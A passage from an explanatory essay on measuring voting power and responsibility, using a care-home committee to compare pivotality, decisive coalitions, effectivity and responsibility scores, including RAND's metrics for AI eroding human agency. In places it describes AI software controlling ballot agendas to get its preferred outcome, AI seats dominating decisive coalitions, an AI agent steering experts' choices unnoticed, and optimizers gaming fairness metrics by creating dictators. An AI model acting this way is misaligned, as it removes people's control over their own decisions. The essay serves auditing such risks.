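| Fixed outcome: each voter | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Control and informativeness rank the four monotone rules in the same order. Under the odd-even rule, however, control is at its maximum and informativeness is zero. In Machover's committee of five, by contrast, any four votes settle the outcome, so each member's control is zero, but each vote alone carries 0.35 bits of information about the outcome.

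When people choose independently, informativeness is a good indicator of a degenerate structure, but it has a serious fault as a target. An AI system told to maximize the sum of the members' scores could do so by making one person a dictator. Under majority rule the three members' scores add up to 0.57 bits, but when A alone decides they add up to 1 bit. No rule with independent votes can give a higher sum, because the separate contributions can't exceed the single bit that the outcome contains.

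This happens because informativeness shrinks roughly with the square of a voter's steering, so its total is low when influence is spread over many people. Among 101 voters under majority rule, each vote moves the chance of a yes by 8 percentage points but carries less than 0.005 bits of information about the outcome. Adding up 2S − 1 avoids this problem, since with three voters the total is 3/2 under majority rule and only 1 under a dictator.

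### Members who know something about the others

A score of zero for the odd-even rule assumes that A can't predict the other votes. Suppose instead that B and C each vote yes 80 per cent of the time, independently, and that A knows this. The probability that they cast an even number of yes votes is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The visiting hours are therefore extended with probability 0.68 if A votes yes and 0.32 if A votes no, a difference of 0.36. Under majority rule with the same colleagues, A's vote would make a difference of 0.32, so A can steer the outcome slightly better under the odd-even rule.

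A has this influence because B and C are predictable. Kořenek and colleagues give a two-input version in which one input is a fair coin and the other is yes 80 per cent of the time. Only the coin carries information about the outcome (0.28 bits).

The effect soon disappears in larger groups. If k other people each vote yes with probability p, A's vote changes the chance of a yes by |2p − 1|ᵏ. With 29 other residents who each vote yes 80 per cent of the time, the change is about four in ten million. For A's vote to make a difference of 0.56, each of the 29 would have to vote one particular way 99 per cent of the time.

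A member who sees the other slips before voting is in a much stronger position, because they can get either outcome with certainty. If the number of yes votes so far is even, a yes makes the outcome yes and a no makes it no. If the number is odd, the effects are reversed. Many stairwell lights work like this, with a switch on each floor that always changes the light. Anyone in the stairwell can see whether the light is on and so has complete control of it, while someone who had to set a switch from another building, without seeing the light, would have no control.

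A voter's pivotality is the probability that they could choose the outcome if they voted last, having seen all the other votes. Under a monotone rule, seeing the other votes doesn't help, because anyone who wants a yes can safely vote yes whatever the others did. Pivotality under such a rule therefore also describes voters who can't see the other votes. Under the odd-even rule, seeing them raises a voter's chance of getting the outcome they want from one half to certainty.

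But only one person can vote last. If A, B and C announce their votes in turn, C chooses the outcome and the other two have no effect on it. Voting in turn doesn't change A's pivotality, which depends on what would happen if A's vote changed while the other votes stayed the same. In practice, C would respond to A's change by changing too. If the care home's software added a vote of its own after reading the residents' slips, the software would decide the outcome, but each resident would still have a pivotality of 1.

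The same problem arises in computer science in *collective coin flipping*, where people who don't trust each other try to produce a fair random bit together. If everyone commits to a bit before seeing the others, the odd-even rule gives a fair result as long as at least one person tosses an honest coin, however the rest behave. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping*, a survey of such protocols, notes that the method fails when messages can arrive in any order within a round, because the last player to speak can see the other bits and then choose the result.

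Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, looked for rules under which unfair players could bias the result only slightly. They connected this problem to making Banzhaf values as small as possible, since high pivotality makes a rule easier for an unfair player to bias. Some of their schemes resist unfair players significantly better than majority voting does.

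### Whether each vote causes the outcome

Some theorists of causation would object to saying that A's vote has no influence on the odd-even committee. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) consider almost the same case, in which two independent fair inputs determine an outcome by the odd-even rule, and use it to reject measures that give each input a score of zero. They argue that if a causal link has zero strength, deleting it from the model should not make the model wrong. Deleting the link from A would make a model of the committee wrong, because the outcome matches A's vote whenever B and C both vote no and is the opposite of A's vote whenever exactly one of B and C votes yes.

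In their own measure, they treat each causal link as a wire. To find the strength of A's link, they imagine cutting the wire between A's slip and the clerk and feeding the clerk's end a random vote with the same probabilities as A's. The strength is the distance, in bits, between the joint distributions of votes and outcomes before and after the cut. When the causes are independent, this equals the mutual information between A's vote and the outcome given the other votes, which is 1 bit for the odd-even rule and half a bit for majority rule. So for fair-coin committees, causal strength, control and pivotality are equal.

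*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) also defines influence through intervention, and one of its examples shows that this influence can differ greatly from what a person is able to do. In care home terms, two clerks each copy A's vote, and the outcome is yes only if the copies differ. As long as both clerks copy correctly, the outcome is no however A votes. But if somebody sets the second copy to a fixed value, A's vote determines the outcome. Ay and Polani's measure holds that copy fixed, so it gives A's vote an information flow of 1 bit.

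1 bit is the right answer for an engineer who wants to know which wires the machine depends on, but the wire-cutting experiment also shows why it is wrong for A. If somebody secretly replaced A's slip with a coin toss, the announced result would differ from the result of the real slips half of the time. A's chance of getting longer visiting hours would still be one half, so A would lose nothing by having no vote.

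Other researchers think the 1 bit belongs to the group even when it is read as a statement about causes. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, criticize transfer entropy, a widely used measure of influence between time series, for crediting a single source with influence that can't be located in that source. Kořenek and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which an input or set of inputs counts as a cause only if it carries information about the outcome no matter which of the other inputs are known, even if none are. On the odd-even committee, no single vote or pair of votes passes this test, so only the three votes together count as a cause.

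Kořenek and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of this definition. In their two-input example, the fair coin becomes a cause merely because the other input is no longer a fair coin. Whether A's vote is a cause therefore depends on how B tends to vote, even when the mechanism is unchanged. This seems odd, but it is correct for steering, because what A can bring about depends on how well A can predict B.

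### Allowing only monotone rules

A defender of pivotality can reply by excluding the odd-even rule in advance, as the voting literature largely does already. Kirsch's definition of a voting system requires monotonicity, which means that an extra yes can't defeat a motion that would otherwise pass. Koster and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of a simple game. Nobody proposes dropping it in councils and legislatures.

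For yes-or-no ballots with independent fair-coin votes the reply works, because a higher total pivotality then means that people get their way more often.

However, much of what an AI system arranges isn't a yes-or-no ballot. *The Measurement of Voting Power as a Special Case* (Diskin and Koppel, 2014) treats voting as one instance of political power among others. Suppose that three residents each choose one of three dishes for a shared dinner. The software numbers the dishes 0, 1 and 2, adds up the three choices, divides by 3 and serves the dish whose number is the remainder. Whatever the other two choose, each resident could have got any of the three dishes by choosing differently, so each has the maximum control, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. But if the others choose at random, knowing one resident's choice doesn't help predict which dish is served. Monotonicity can't exclude this arrangement as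 it stands, because the condition needs an order from no to yes and dishes have none. Excluding it would take a substitute condition, such as requiring that choosing a dish never makes that dish less likely.

Such couplings also arise without a designed voting rule. Programs that detect edges in images often compare neighbouring pixels by the odd-even rule. Kořenek and colleagues simulated a detailed model of a human nerve cell in which two simultaneous inputs produce a weaker response than either would alone. Together, the inputs carried 0.46 bits of information about the activity of the cell's dendrite, though neither carried a detectable amount by itself. An AI system that coordinates a building's doors, heating and schedules could easily make one person's action depend on another's in a similar way, even if nobody asked for it.

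It also matters where the auditor applies the condition. Suppose each resident has a button for more heating, and software uses the odd-even rule to combine the presses into one signal that controls the boiler. The boiler's own rule is monotone, since a yes signal always means more heat, so the fault appears only when the auditor traces the whole path from the buttons to the temperature. With thirty residents, an exhaustive check would compare about 16 billion pairs of profiles. A small random sample would reveal the odd-even rule's fault almost at once, because an extra yes turns a yes into a no in half of all pairs, but it could easily miss a rule that violates the condition in only a few profiles.

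## Groups that can force a decision, and RAND's model of lost human agency

Ada and Ben, two residents of the care home, dress for dinner in separate rooms, and each can wear a white shirt or a blue one. Ada wants the shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ. Once one of them has dressed, the other's choice settles whether the shirts match. But neither has a shirt that guarantees the outcome they want.

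The philosopher Allan Gibbard raised the problem behind this story in 1974, in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim*. He was responding to the economist Amartya Sen, who had proved in 1970 that no method of turning preferences into a social choice can always respect both private rights and unanimous wishes. Sen assumed that at least two people each have a right over some private matter, such as what to wear. By this he meant that if two outcomes differ only in that matter, the person's own preference between them must prevail.

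With the shirts, rights of this kind conflict with each other even before anybody brings in unanimous wishes. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both wear white. Ben would rather have worn blue, so his right excludes this outcome.
- Ada wears white and Ben wears blue. Ada would rather have worn blue, so her right excludes it.
- Both wear blue. Ben would rather have worn white, so his right excludes it.
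- Ada wears blue and Ben wears white. Ada would rather have worn white, so her right excludes it.

No outcome is left, even though Ada and Ben can each still put on a shirt. The contradiction comes from treating Ada's freedom to pick a shirt as a right to the result she wants. The shirts differ exactly when the number of blue ones is odd, so Ada and Ben form an odd-even committee of two.

### Securing a result in advance or in reply

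Game theorists call the ability to secure a result *effectivity* and define it in two ways. F(a, b) is the outcome when a person chooses a and everyone else chooses b.

- A person is *alpha-effective* for a result if there is some a for which F(a, b) is that result for every b.
- A person is *beta-effective* for a result if for every b there is some a for which F(a, b) is that result.

The definitions differ only in the order of "some" and "every". Someone who is alpha-effective can choose without knowing what the others will do, while someone who is only beta-effective has to see the others' choices first. Anyone who is alpha-effective is also beta-effective, because the same choice works whatever the others do.

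Ada is beta-effective for both a match and a mismatch, but alpha-effective for neither. The most she can guarantee in advance is an even chance of either, which she gets by tossing a coin to pick her shirt.

| Rule and voter | Results the voter can secure in advance | Results the voter can secure in reply |
|---|---|---|
| A decides: A | both | both |
| A decides: B or C | neither | neither |
| Majority: each voter | neither | neither |
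| Unanimity: each voter | only a no | only a no |
| Odd-even: each voter | neither | both |
| Fixed outcome: each voter | only a yes | only a yes |

The odd-even rule makes everyone beta-effective for both results and nobody alpha-effective for either. Under any yes-or-no rule, being beta-effective for both results is the same as being pivotal in every profile, so the perfect score in the right-hand column repeats the perfect pivotality score. The entry for the fixed outcome is a technicality, since each voter can "secure" a yes only because a yes happens anyway. An auditor should therefore check both results before crediting anyone with power.

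Beta-effectivity also depends on what the other people cannot do. A can respond to any joint choice by B and C with a vote that produces a yes exactly when B and C have no joint choice that guarantees a no. Under majority rule, B and C can guarantee a no by both voting no, so A isn't beta-effective for a yes. Under the odd-even rule, no pair of voters can guarantee an outcome, so each voter is beta-effective. An AI system told to make every resident beta-effective could therefore do so by taking away the ability of groups of residents to secure an outcome together.

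Alpha-effectivity has a different drawback as a score for individuals. At most one person can be alpha-effective for both results, because two such people could demand opposite results and both can't get their way. Under majority rule nobody is alpha-effective for both, though most people would call that rule a fair way to share power. The definition is more useful for groups.

### Decisive coalitions

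A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreed choice becomes the outcome whatever everyone else does. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow’s theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, credits the notion to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Under majority rule with three voters, the minimal decisive coalitions are the three pairs.

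Arrow used such coalitions to prove that a few reasonable-looking demands on a voting method lead to a dictator. Suppose the home has to rank three visiting slots, and the residents' preferences are these:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | afternoons | evenings | weekends |
| B | evenings | weekends | afternoons |
| C | weekends | afternoons | evenings |

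Suppose also that A and C together are decisive, and so are A and B. A and C both prefer afternoons to evenings, so the home's ranking must put afternoons above evenings. A and B both prefer evenings to weekends, so it must also put evenings above weekends. To be consistent, the ranking must therefore put afternoons above weekends. But B and C both prefer weekends to afternoons, so A, the only member of both coalitions, has prevailed against everyone else.

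Arrow also required that the home's ranking of two slots depend only on how people rank those two. So whenever A prefers afternoons to weekends and the others don't, the home must rank afternoons higher, whatever anybody thinks of evenings. Similar steps extend A's power to every other pair. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) outlines the general argument. The overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive, and for any group, either the group or the people outside it must be decisive. In a finite population, a single person must therefore belong to every decisive coalition and be decisive alone.

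Majority rule avoids this because it doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. With these preferences, afternoons beat evenings, evenings beat weekends, and weekends beat afternoons, each by two votes to one.

### RAND's metrics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warned in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken voting and other explicit controls until the loss of human influence was effectively irreversible. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) tried to make that loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American nonprofit that studies public policy. Boudreaux explains in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), that they started with the mathematics of group decisions, added AI members to the groups, and examined how many humans and AIs the decisive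 coalitions contained as conditions changed.

They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the composition of the minimal ones. All three need only a list of who can force what, so they can apply to a cabinet, a company board or a care home. The two researchers also identify three routes by which AI reduces human agency:

- *Human disenfranchisement* leaves fewer humans in decision-making roles.
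- *AI enfranchisement* gives decision-making power to AI systems, which changes who makes up the decisive groups.
- *AI agenda control* means that AI systems influence which alternatives reach the human decision-makers.

The formal end state of the process is "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". Moon and Boudreaux present it as a reference point for monitoring how far people are from a loss they could not reverse.

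The metrics are easy to compute for the five test rules if we take the distribution to mean how many decisive coalitions there are and who belongs to them. The last two columns separate the ability to force a yes from the ability to force a no.

| Rule | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Minimal size | Smallest groups that can force a yes | Smallest groups that can force a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
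| A decides | 4 | A | 1 | A | A |
| Majority | 4 | the three pairs | 2 | any pair | any pair |
| Unanimity | 1 | all three voters | 3 | all three voters | any one voter |
| Odd-even | 1 | all three voters | 3 | all three voters | all three voters |
| Fixed outcome (yes) | 0 | none | none | nobody needed | none |

If a larger minimal coalition means that more people share power, then unanimity and the odd-even rule both rank above majority rule. Neither deserves to, because unanimity produces gridlock and the odd-even rule leaves each voter unable to steer the outcome. Changing from unanimity to majority rule would lower the minimal size from 3 to 2, and someone watching only that number would record the change as a loss of human agency.

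Unanimity and the odd-even rule also get identical scores on all three metrics, because they have the same decisive coalitions and every member is human. But any one voter can force a no under unanimity, while only the whole group can force either outcome under the odd-even rule. An audit that listed the coalitions able to force a yes separately from those able to force a no would show the difference.

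The number of voters matters too. If all thirty residents vote yes under the odd-even rule, the number of yes votes is even, so the outcome is no. On a literal reading of the definition, the home then has no decisive coalition, even though the residents could get a yes by having one of them vote no.

Counting the minimal coalitions works much better. Majority rule has three, while no other test rule has more than one. Majority rule also has the most for every odd number of voters. No minimal coalition can contain another, and a theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 limits how many such groups a population can form. Any two decisive coalitions must also share a member, or they could force opposite outcomes. Majority rule is the only rule that meets this condition and reaches Sperner's limit. An AI system that maximized the count on a fixed committee would therefore choose majority rule, whereas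 one that maximized total pivotality would choose the odd-even rule. But if the system could also change the committee, it could raise the count from 3 to 10 by adding two AI members.

### Whether unanimity is the end state

Taken literally, Moon and Boudreaux's description of the end state fits three of the five test rules, because each has a single minimal coalition. When A decides, that coalition is A alone. Under unanimity and the odd-even rule, it is the whole committee. A home in which every decision needed the consent of all thirty residents would also fit the description, since it would have one minimal coalition, decisive for all choices, but that coalition would contain no AI.

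Moon and Boudreaux are presumably thinking of a small group, mostly or entirely AI, that holds the same power in every domain. The description doesn't require this, so an auditor has to read it together with the coalition's size and composition. The auditor should also ask whether the people under a rule could vote to replace it.

Gafni (2025) studies this last question in general. He calls a voting rule self-maintaining if no other rule can replace it in a vote held under the current rule. In that vote, people support whichever rule they expect to serve them better. In one version of his model, where votes are independent and unbiased, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining.

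The success rates from the odd-even committee show why. With fair-coin votes, a member gets the outcome they voted for with probability 5/8 under unanimity and 3/4 under majority rule. If somebody proposes to replace unanimity with majority rule, all three members gain, all three vote yes, and the proposal passes. Under the odd-even rule each member's success is only 1/2, so all three vote for majority rule again and the odd number of yes votes carries it. (Thirty residents who did the same would cast an even number of yes votes and defeat their own proposal.)

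Majority rule is more stable. Any two of the three members could replace it, but no rule gives both of them a success rate above 3/4, because their rates can't add up to more than 3/2. They could replace it only by voting for a change that makes no difference to them. For example, A and B would do just as well under a rule where C's vote didn't count and the outcome was yes unless both A and B voted no. If A alone decides, A's success rate is 1, and every other rule would lower it. A's vote alone also determines whether the rule changes, so the rule stays.

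Unanimity and dictatorship therefore both have a single minimal coalition, but only the dictatorship is safe from its own voters. If the dictator is an AI system, this matches the first of Boudreaux's three reasons for thinking the end state would be hard to reverse, which is that the AIs would have to decide to hand power back. His other two reasons, which a list of coalitions can't show, are that people might have lost the skills to take over again and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux accordingly recommend that organizations separately test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so.

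### Giving AI systems a seat

A committee of five residents that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three of the five, and all are entirely human. If two residents lose their seats and nobody replaces them, the minimal size drops from 3 to 2 and the number of minimal coalitions from 10 to 3, but the composition remains entirely human. If AI systems take over seats instead, the size and number stay the same and only the composition changes.

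| AI seats out of 5 | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Mixed | Only AI | Average human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The average human share falls by 20 points with each AI seat. The number of all-human coalitions falls by six with the first AI seat, by three with the second, and to zero with the third. From then on the residents can't pass anything without an AI's vote, and the AIs can pass whatever they agree on. Moon and Boudreaux want to detect nonlinear changes like this one, which an average wouldn't show.

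They also suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The wording would matter. Suppose four residents and one AI system must all agree to any change. The only decisive coalition is 80 per cent human, which would satisfy most thresholds, but the AI can block every proposal. A stricter requirement would be that some all-human group is decisive. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of seats, this is equivalent to forbidding an all-AI decisive coalition. Where the rules contain vetoes, the two requirements can differ, as they do in this example.

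Counting members also assumes that they are separate. Suppose that two of the five seats belong to copies of the same AI model, which always vote alike. The minimal coalitions are still 60 per cent human on average. But if the copies cast their joint vote by coin flip and each resident independently does the same, the pair is pivotal with probability 3/4 and each resident with probability 1/4. If the two AIs had voted independently, every member would have been pivotal with probability 3/8.

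Human voters could form a similar bloc without any AI holding a seat. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI proxies could help citizens respond to many more ballot initiatives than they can study now, which may well increase participation. But if thousands of citizens ask the same model how to vote and accept its answer, the model determines much of their choice, even though every member of the coalition is human.

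People seem to accept such answers readily, even in their own field. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference used an AI coding agent to analyse data and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants, who didn't know this, went with the agent's choice 86 per cent of the time.

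An 86 per cent match means that the agent's preference moved the probability of an option by 72 percentage points, by the same 2S − 1 formula as for the odd-even committee. Because a coin set the preference, the match can't be explained by the agent happening to share the experts' views. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, about 17 points. However, in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, against 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

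More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when asked to justify their choices. Interviewing committee members would therefore be a poor way to find out who is deciding. Measuring composition properly probably takes an experiment like this one, in which researchers vary the advice at random and count how often decisions follow it.

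### Writing the ballot

The experts in that trial could still choose the option the agent argued against. An AI that controls the agenda can remove an option before anyone considers it. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, since the AI casts no vote and people don't know what it has excluded.

In the example of the three residents, the home's software might choose which two visiting slots go on the ballot. Afternoons beat evenings, evenings beat weekends, and weekends beat afternoons, so the software can produce any of the three results by choosing the pair. The residents still vote freely by majority rule on every ballot, each has a pivotality of 1/2, and the minimal coalitions are the same three all-human pairs as before.

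Agenda control doesn't require the circular preferences that this example depends on. If all three residents liked afternoons best, the software could still leave afternoons off the agenda, and the scores would not change.

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) studies AI-written proposals that agents accept or reject by comparing them with the status quo. In the simplest version, an agent votes for a proposal if it is closer to what the agent wants than the status quo is. Suppose visiting hours now end at 6 pm, and A, B and C would like them to end at 7, 8 and 10 pm respectively. B and C will both accept any time after 6 and before 10, because it is closer than 6 to the time each of them wants. The software can therefore win a majority for any closing time between 6 and 10 pm with a single proposal.

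If the software's goal is to save on evening staff, it could propose 6.05 pm, and all three residents would vote for it. If its goal is long visiting hours, it could propose 9.55 pm and win by two votes to one. In general, if the middle voter wants m and the status quo is r, anything between r and 2m − r passes, so a wider range of proposals can pass when the status quo is further from m. If visiting hours already ended at 8 pm, no proposal could pass.

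An auditor who computes an index on the ballot alone will miss all this. Scoring the whole process, with the choice of ballot treated as one more move, fixes the problem. For the visiting slots, no group of residents can then secure afternoons, because the software may leave afternoons off the ballot. The minimal coalitions become the software plus any two residents. Composition now correctly indicates a loss of human agency, as the human share falls from 100 to 67 per cent. Minimal size is misleading again, because it rises from 2 to 3.

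Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluations that measure when AI systems influence which alternatives reach people, and RAND is developing "agency audits" for new models. Boudreaux mentions one warning sign, how often humans override an AI's recommendation, but it would be of little use here because all three residents would vote for closing at 6.05, and nobody overrides a proposal that passes unanimously. A better test might be to ask residents for their own proposals before the software publishes its ballot, then check how many of those proposals appear on it.

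Allowing residents to make counter-proposals would help more. In the closing-time case, 8 pm beats every other time in a majority vote, so B could propose it and the software would lose its advantage. Counter-proposals would not solve the case with the circular preferences, because every slot loses to one of the others, so whoever decides when the voting stops decides the result.

Residents also need the time and skill to draft a counter-proposal, and AI could supply some of both. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes this argument about legislators, who often depend on lobbyists for the technical wording of bills. A legislator who drafts with a trustworthy AI tool under their exclusive control may keep more control of the agenda than one who relies on corporate lobbyists. A metric that counts every AI contribution as a loss of human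 influence would get this case wrong. The tool should count as a separate member of the coalition only if someone other than the legislator decides what it leaves out.

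## A unanimous vote in which no single vote made the difference

Suppose eleven residents of the care home vote on a proposal to end evening visits. Six yes votes are enough to pass it, and all eleven vote yes. A family that can only visit in the evenings later asks who is responsible. Each resident can truthfully reply that the proposal would have passed 10 to 1 if they had voted no, so none of them was pivotal. But the eleven votes alone ended the visits, so it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused this.

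Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*, because it has more causes than were needed to produce it. Measures of causal responsibility deal with cases like this by assessing how much each person contributed, based on what people actually did.

### When a vote counts as a cause

Under the *but-for test*, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the visits had ended by a vote of 6 to 5, each of the six yes votes would pass the test. A single vote passes exactly when the voter is pivotal, so no single vote counts as a cause of the 11–0 result.

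The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a more permissive test in their work on moral responsibility. A vote is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, which means that some group of the votes cast guarantees the outcome with that vote but not without it. Any six of the eleven yes votes guarantee the end of evening visits, but five do not. Every yes vote belongs to a set of six, so all eleven are causes.

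The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl apply the but-for test after allowing other facts to change. For any one resident, if five of the others had voted no, the proposal would have passed 6 to 5, and that resident's vote would have decided it. The vote therefore counts as a cause of the actual 11–0 result.

Without a further condition, this would make almost anything a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain the condition with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is a cause because the bottle's fate would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw is not a cause, even though the bottle's fate would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. The definition also requires his throw to break the bottle in that imagined case when any of the steps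 in between are set back to what really happened. Billy's rock never really hit the bottle, and with that fact restored, the bottle stays whole.

### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern turn this into a score. A person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that person. Someone who is not a cause scores 0.

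Under majority rule, if w people voted for the winning side and q votes were needed, then k = w − q. In the 11–0 vote, k is 5, so each resident has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. At 8–3, each of the eight winners would score 1/3, and at 6–5, each of the six would score 1. The losers always score 0. Unlike Shapley shares, the scores need not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 at 6–5 and to 11/6 at 11–0.

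*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the score qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a complete account of moral responsibility, since it leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

The score also depends on what counts as one change. Suzy scores 1/2 if the bottle's breaking depends on her throw only once Billy doesn't throw. If the model also allows Billy to throw and miss, nothing has to change first and Suzy scores 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a more worrying example, in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. If the large voter could have split the block evenly, one change is enough to make the small voter critical, so the small voter scores 1/2. An auditor who read that as half of full influence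 would be badly wrong, because the large voter wins whenever they keep the block together.

A separate score, the *degree of blame*, is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they knew, or should have known, before acting. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

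On the odd-even committee, every voter is pivotal in every profile, so k is always 0 and everyone, including people who voted the other way, has a degree of responsibility of 1 for every outcome. If A and B vote for longer visiting hours and C votes against, there are two yes votes, so the hours stay as they are. A is fully responsible for the refusal, because if A had voted no, the hours would have been longer. This is correct as a statement about causes, but A had no way of knowing it.

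The degree of blame gives a more sensible result for A. With fair-coin votes, A's blame for a refusal is 1/2 whether A votes yes or no. Under majority rule with three voters, it is 5/8 after a no vote and 0 after a yes vote. An auditor could therefore check how much a person's expected blame depends on their choice. If it is the same whatever the person does, they probably can't steer the outcome.

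### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

A stricter tradition starts from a principle stated by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Many researchers in AI take this to mean that the person must have had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In the terms of the shirts example, the person must at some point have been alpha-effective for the opposite result. None of the eleven residents could have saved the evening visits alone, so on this reading none is responsible. Researchers call such a case a *responsibility gap* or *responsibility void*.

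Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use the launch of American nuclear missiles as an example. The president must give the order, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch. If the president gives the order and an officer refuses to turn a key, nobody is responsible for the missiles not being launched, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

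Under the strict definition, the odd-even committee has a gap in every profile, because no voter can guarantee either result by secret ballot. Chockler and Halpern instead find every voter fully responsible every time, because they take the other votes as they were, whereas the strict definition depends on what a voter could have secured however the others voted.

Naumov and Tao prove that, when everybody can see the moves already made, the only processes without responsibility gaps are *elected dictatorships*. In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of events passes through a point at which one agent can force either outcome. In their example, a dean can decide a matter alone or hand it to a committee of three that votes by majority. The dean is always individually responsible, and the committee members never are. An AI system told to remove every responsibility gap from the care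 home's decisions would therefore have to make somebody a dictator at some stage of each one. The odd-even committee already meets this standard if it votes openly and in turn, because C votes last and can choose the result.

Hidden information complicates the theorem. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Bob could have picked the other straw, but holding him responsible for the result would be unfair. Researchers therefore usually require that the person also knew which action would have prevented the result. The last person to vote in the odd-even committee is in Bob's position if they haven't seen the other slips.

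Responsibility gaps are easier to close if they matter only for harmful outcomes. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and the fish die in any lake that receives two loads. When the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, so nobody is responsible for killing them. Even if they choose in turn, the first two can make it certain that fish will die, although neither could have guaranteed alone that all the fish would survive. But if the first factory moves first and a single company runs the other two, the company can always ensure that each lake receives only one load, which closes the gap.

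Mohsen and Naumov propose *peer k-oversight*, under which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With k = 2, a single rogue AI agent can't cause the harm if the others act to prevent it. They also prove that if any redistribution of control achieves k-oversight, one that gives all the decisions to just k agents does too. This is convenient for an engineer who wants reliable AI agents, but such a simple solution can conflict with preserving people's influence. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that in some processes where the parties act one after another and each makes a meaningful contribution, more than one agent is unavoidably responsible.

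### Four scores for blame under uncertainty

Climate policy raises the same problem with many more participants. In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) wanted scores that leave people few excuses. For example, a country should not escape blame for a disaster because its own emissions were not enough to cause it. Heitzig and Hiller score any group of agents, from one person to everybody, on its responsibility for an undesired event such as the end of evening visits.

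Their formulas use the probability of harm ℓ(v, σ, ζ). Here v is a point in the decision process, σ is the group's plan from that point on, and ζ is a scenario that fixes what everyone outside the group does and anything else to which nobody can attach a probability. If the group makes a choice a, its blame for that choice is one of the following:

- The *guarantee score* (variant 1) uses the probability of harm that remains even if everything goes well, γ(v) = min over σ and ζ of ℓ(v, σ, ζ). Blame is the increase in γ caused by the choice, γ(after a) − γ(before).
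- The *worst-case score* (variant 2) uses the lowest probability of harm that the group can ensure against every scenario, μ(v) = min over σ of max over ζ of ℓ(v, σ, ζ). Blame is μ(after a) − μ(before).
- The *risk score* (variant 3) asks how well the group could have done in each scenario, ω(v, ζ) = min over σ of ℓ(v, σ, ζ). Blame is the largest shortfall in any scenario, ρ(a) = max over ζ of [ω(after a, ζ) − ω(before, ζ)].
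- The *negligence score* (variant 4) subtracts the risk that the group could not avoid, which gives ρ(a) − min over b of ρ(b), where b runs over all the group's options.

Heitzig and Hiller compare these with a benchmark, variant 0, under which a group is to blame only if one of its choices made the harm certain. They add up the scores of a group that makes several choices, so the total can exceed 1. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig later proposed, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021), combining scores r₁, r₂ and so on as 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, so two choices scoring 0.9 each give 0.99.

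Each variant also has a forward-looking version for use before a choice. For variants 1, 2 and 4, this is the most blame the choice could bring. For variant 3, it is the largest influence the group could have on the probability of harm in any scenario.

Heitzig and Hiller then checked the variants against a list of requirements. The table gives their results in plain words, with a dash where a requirement doesn't apply.

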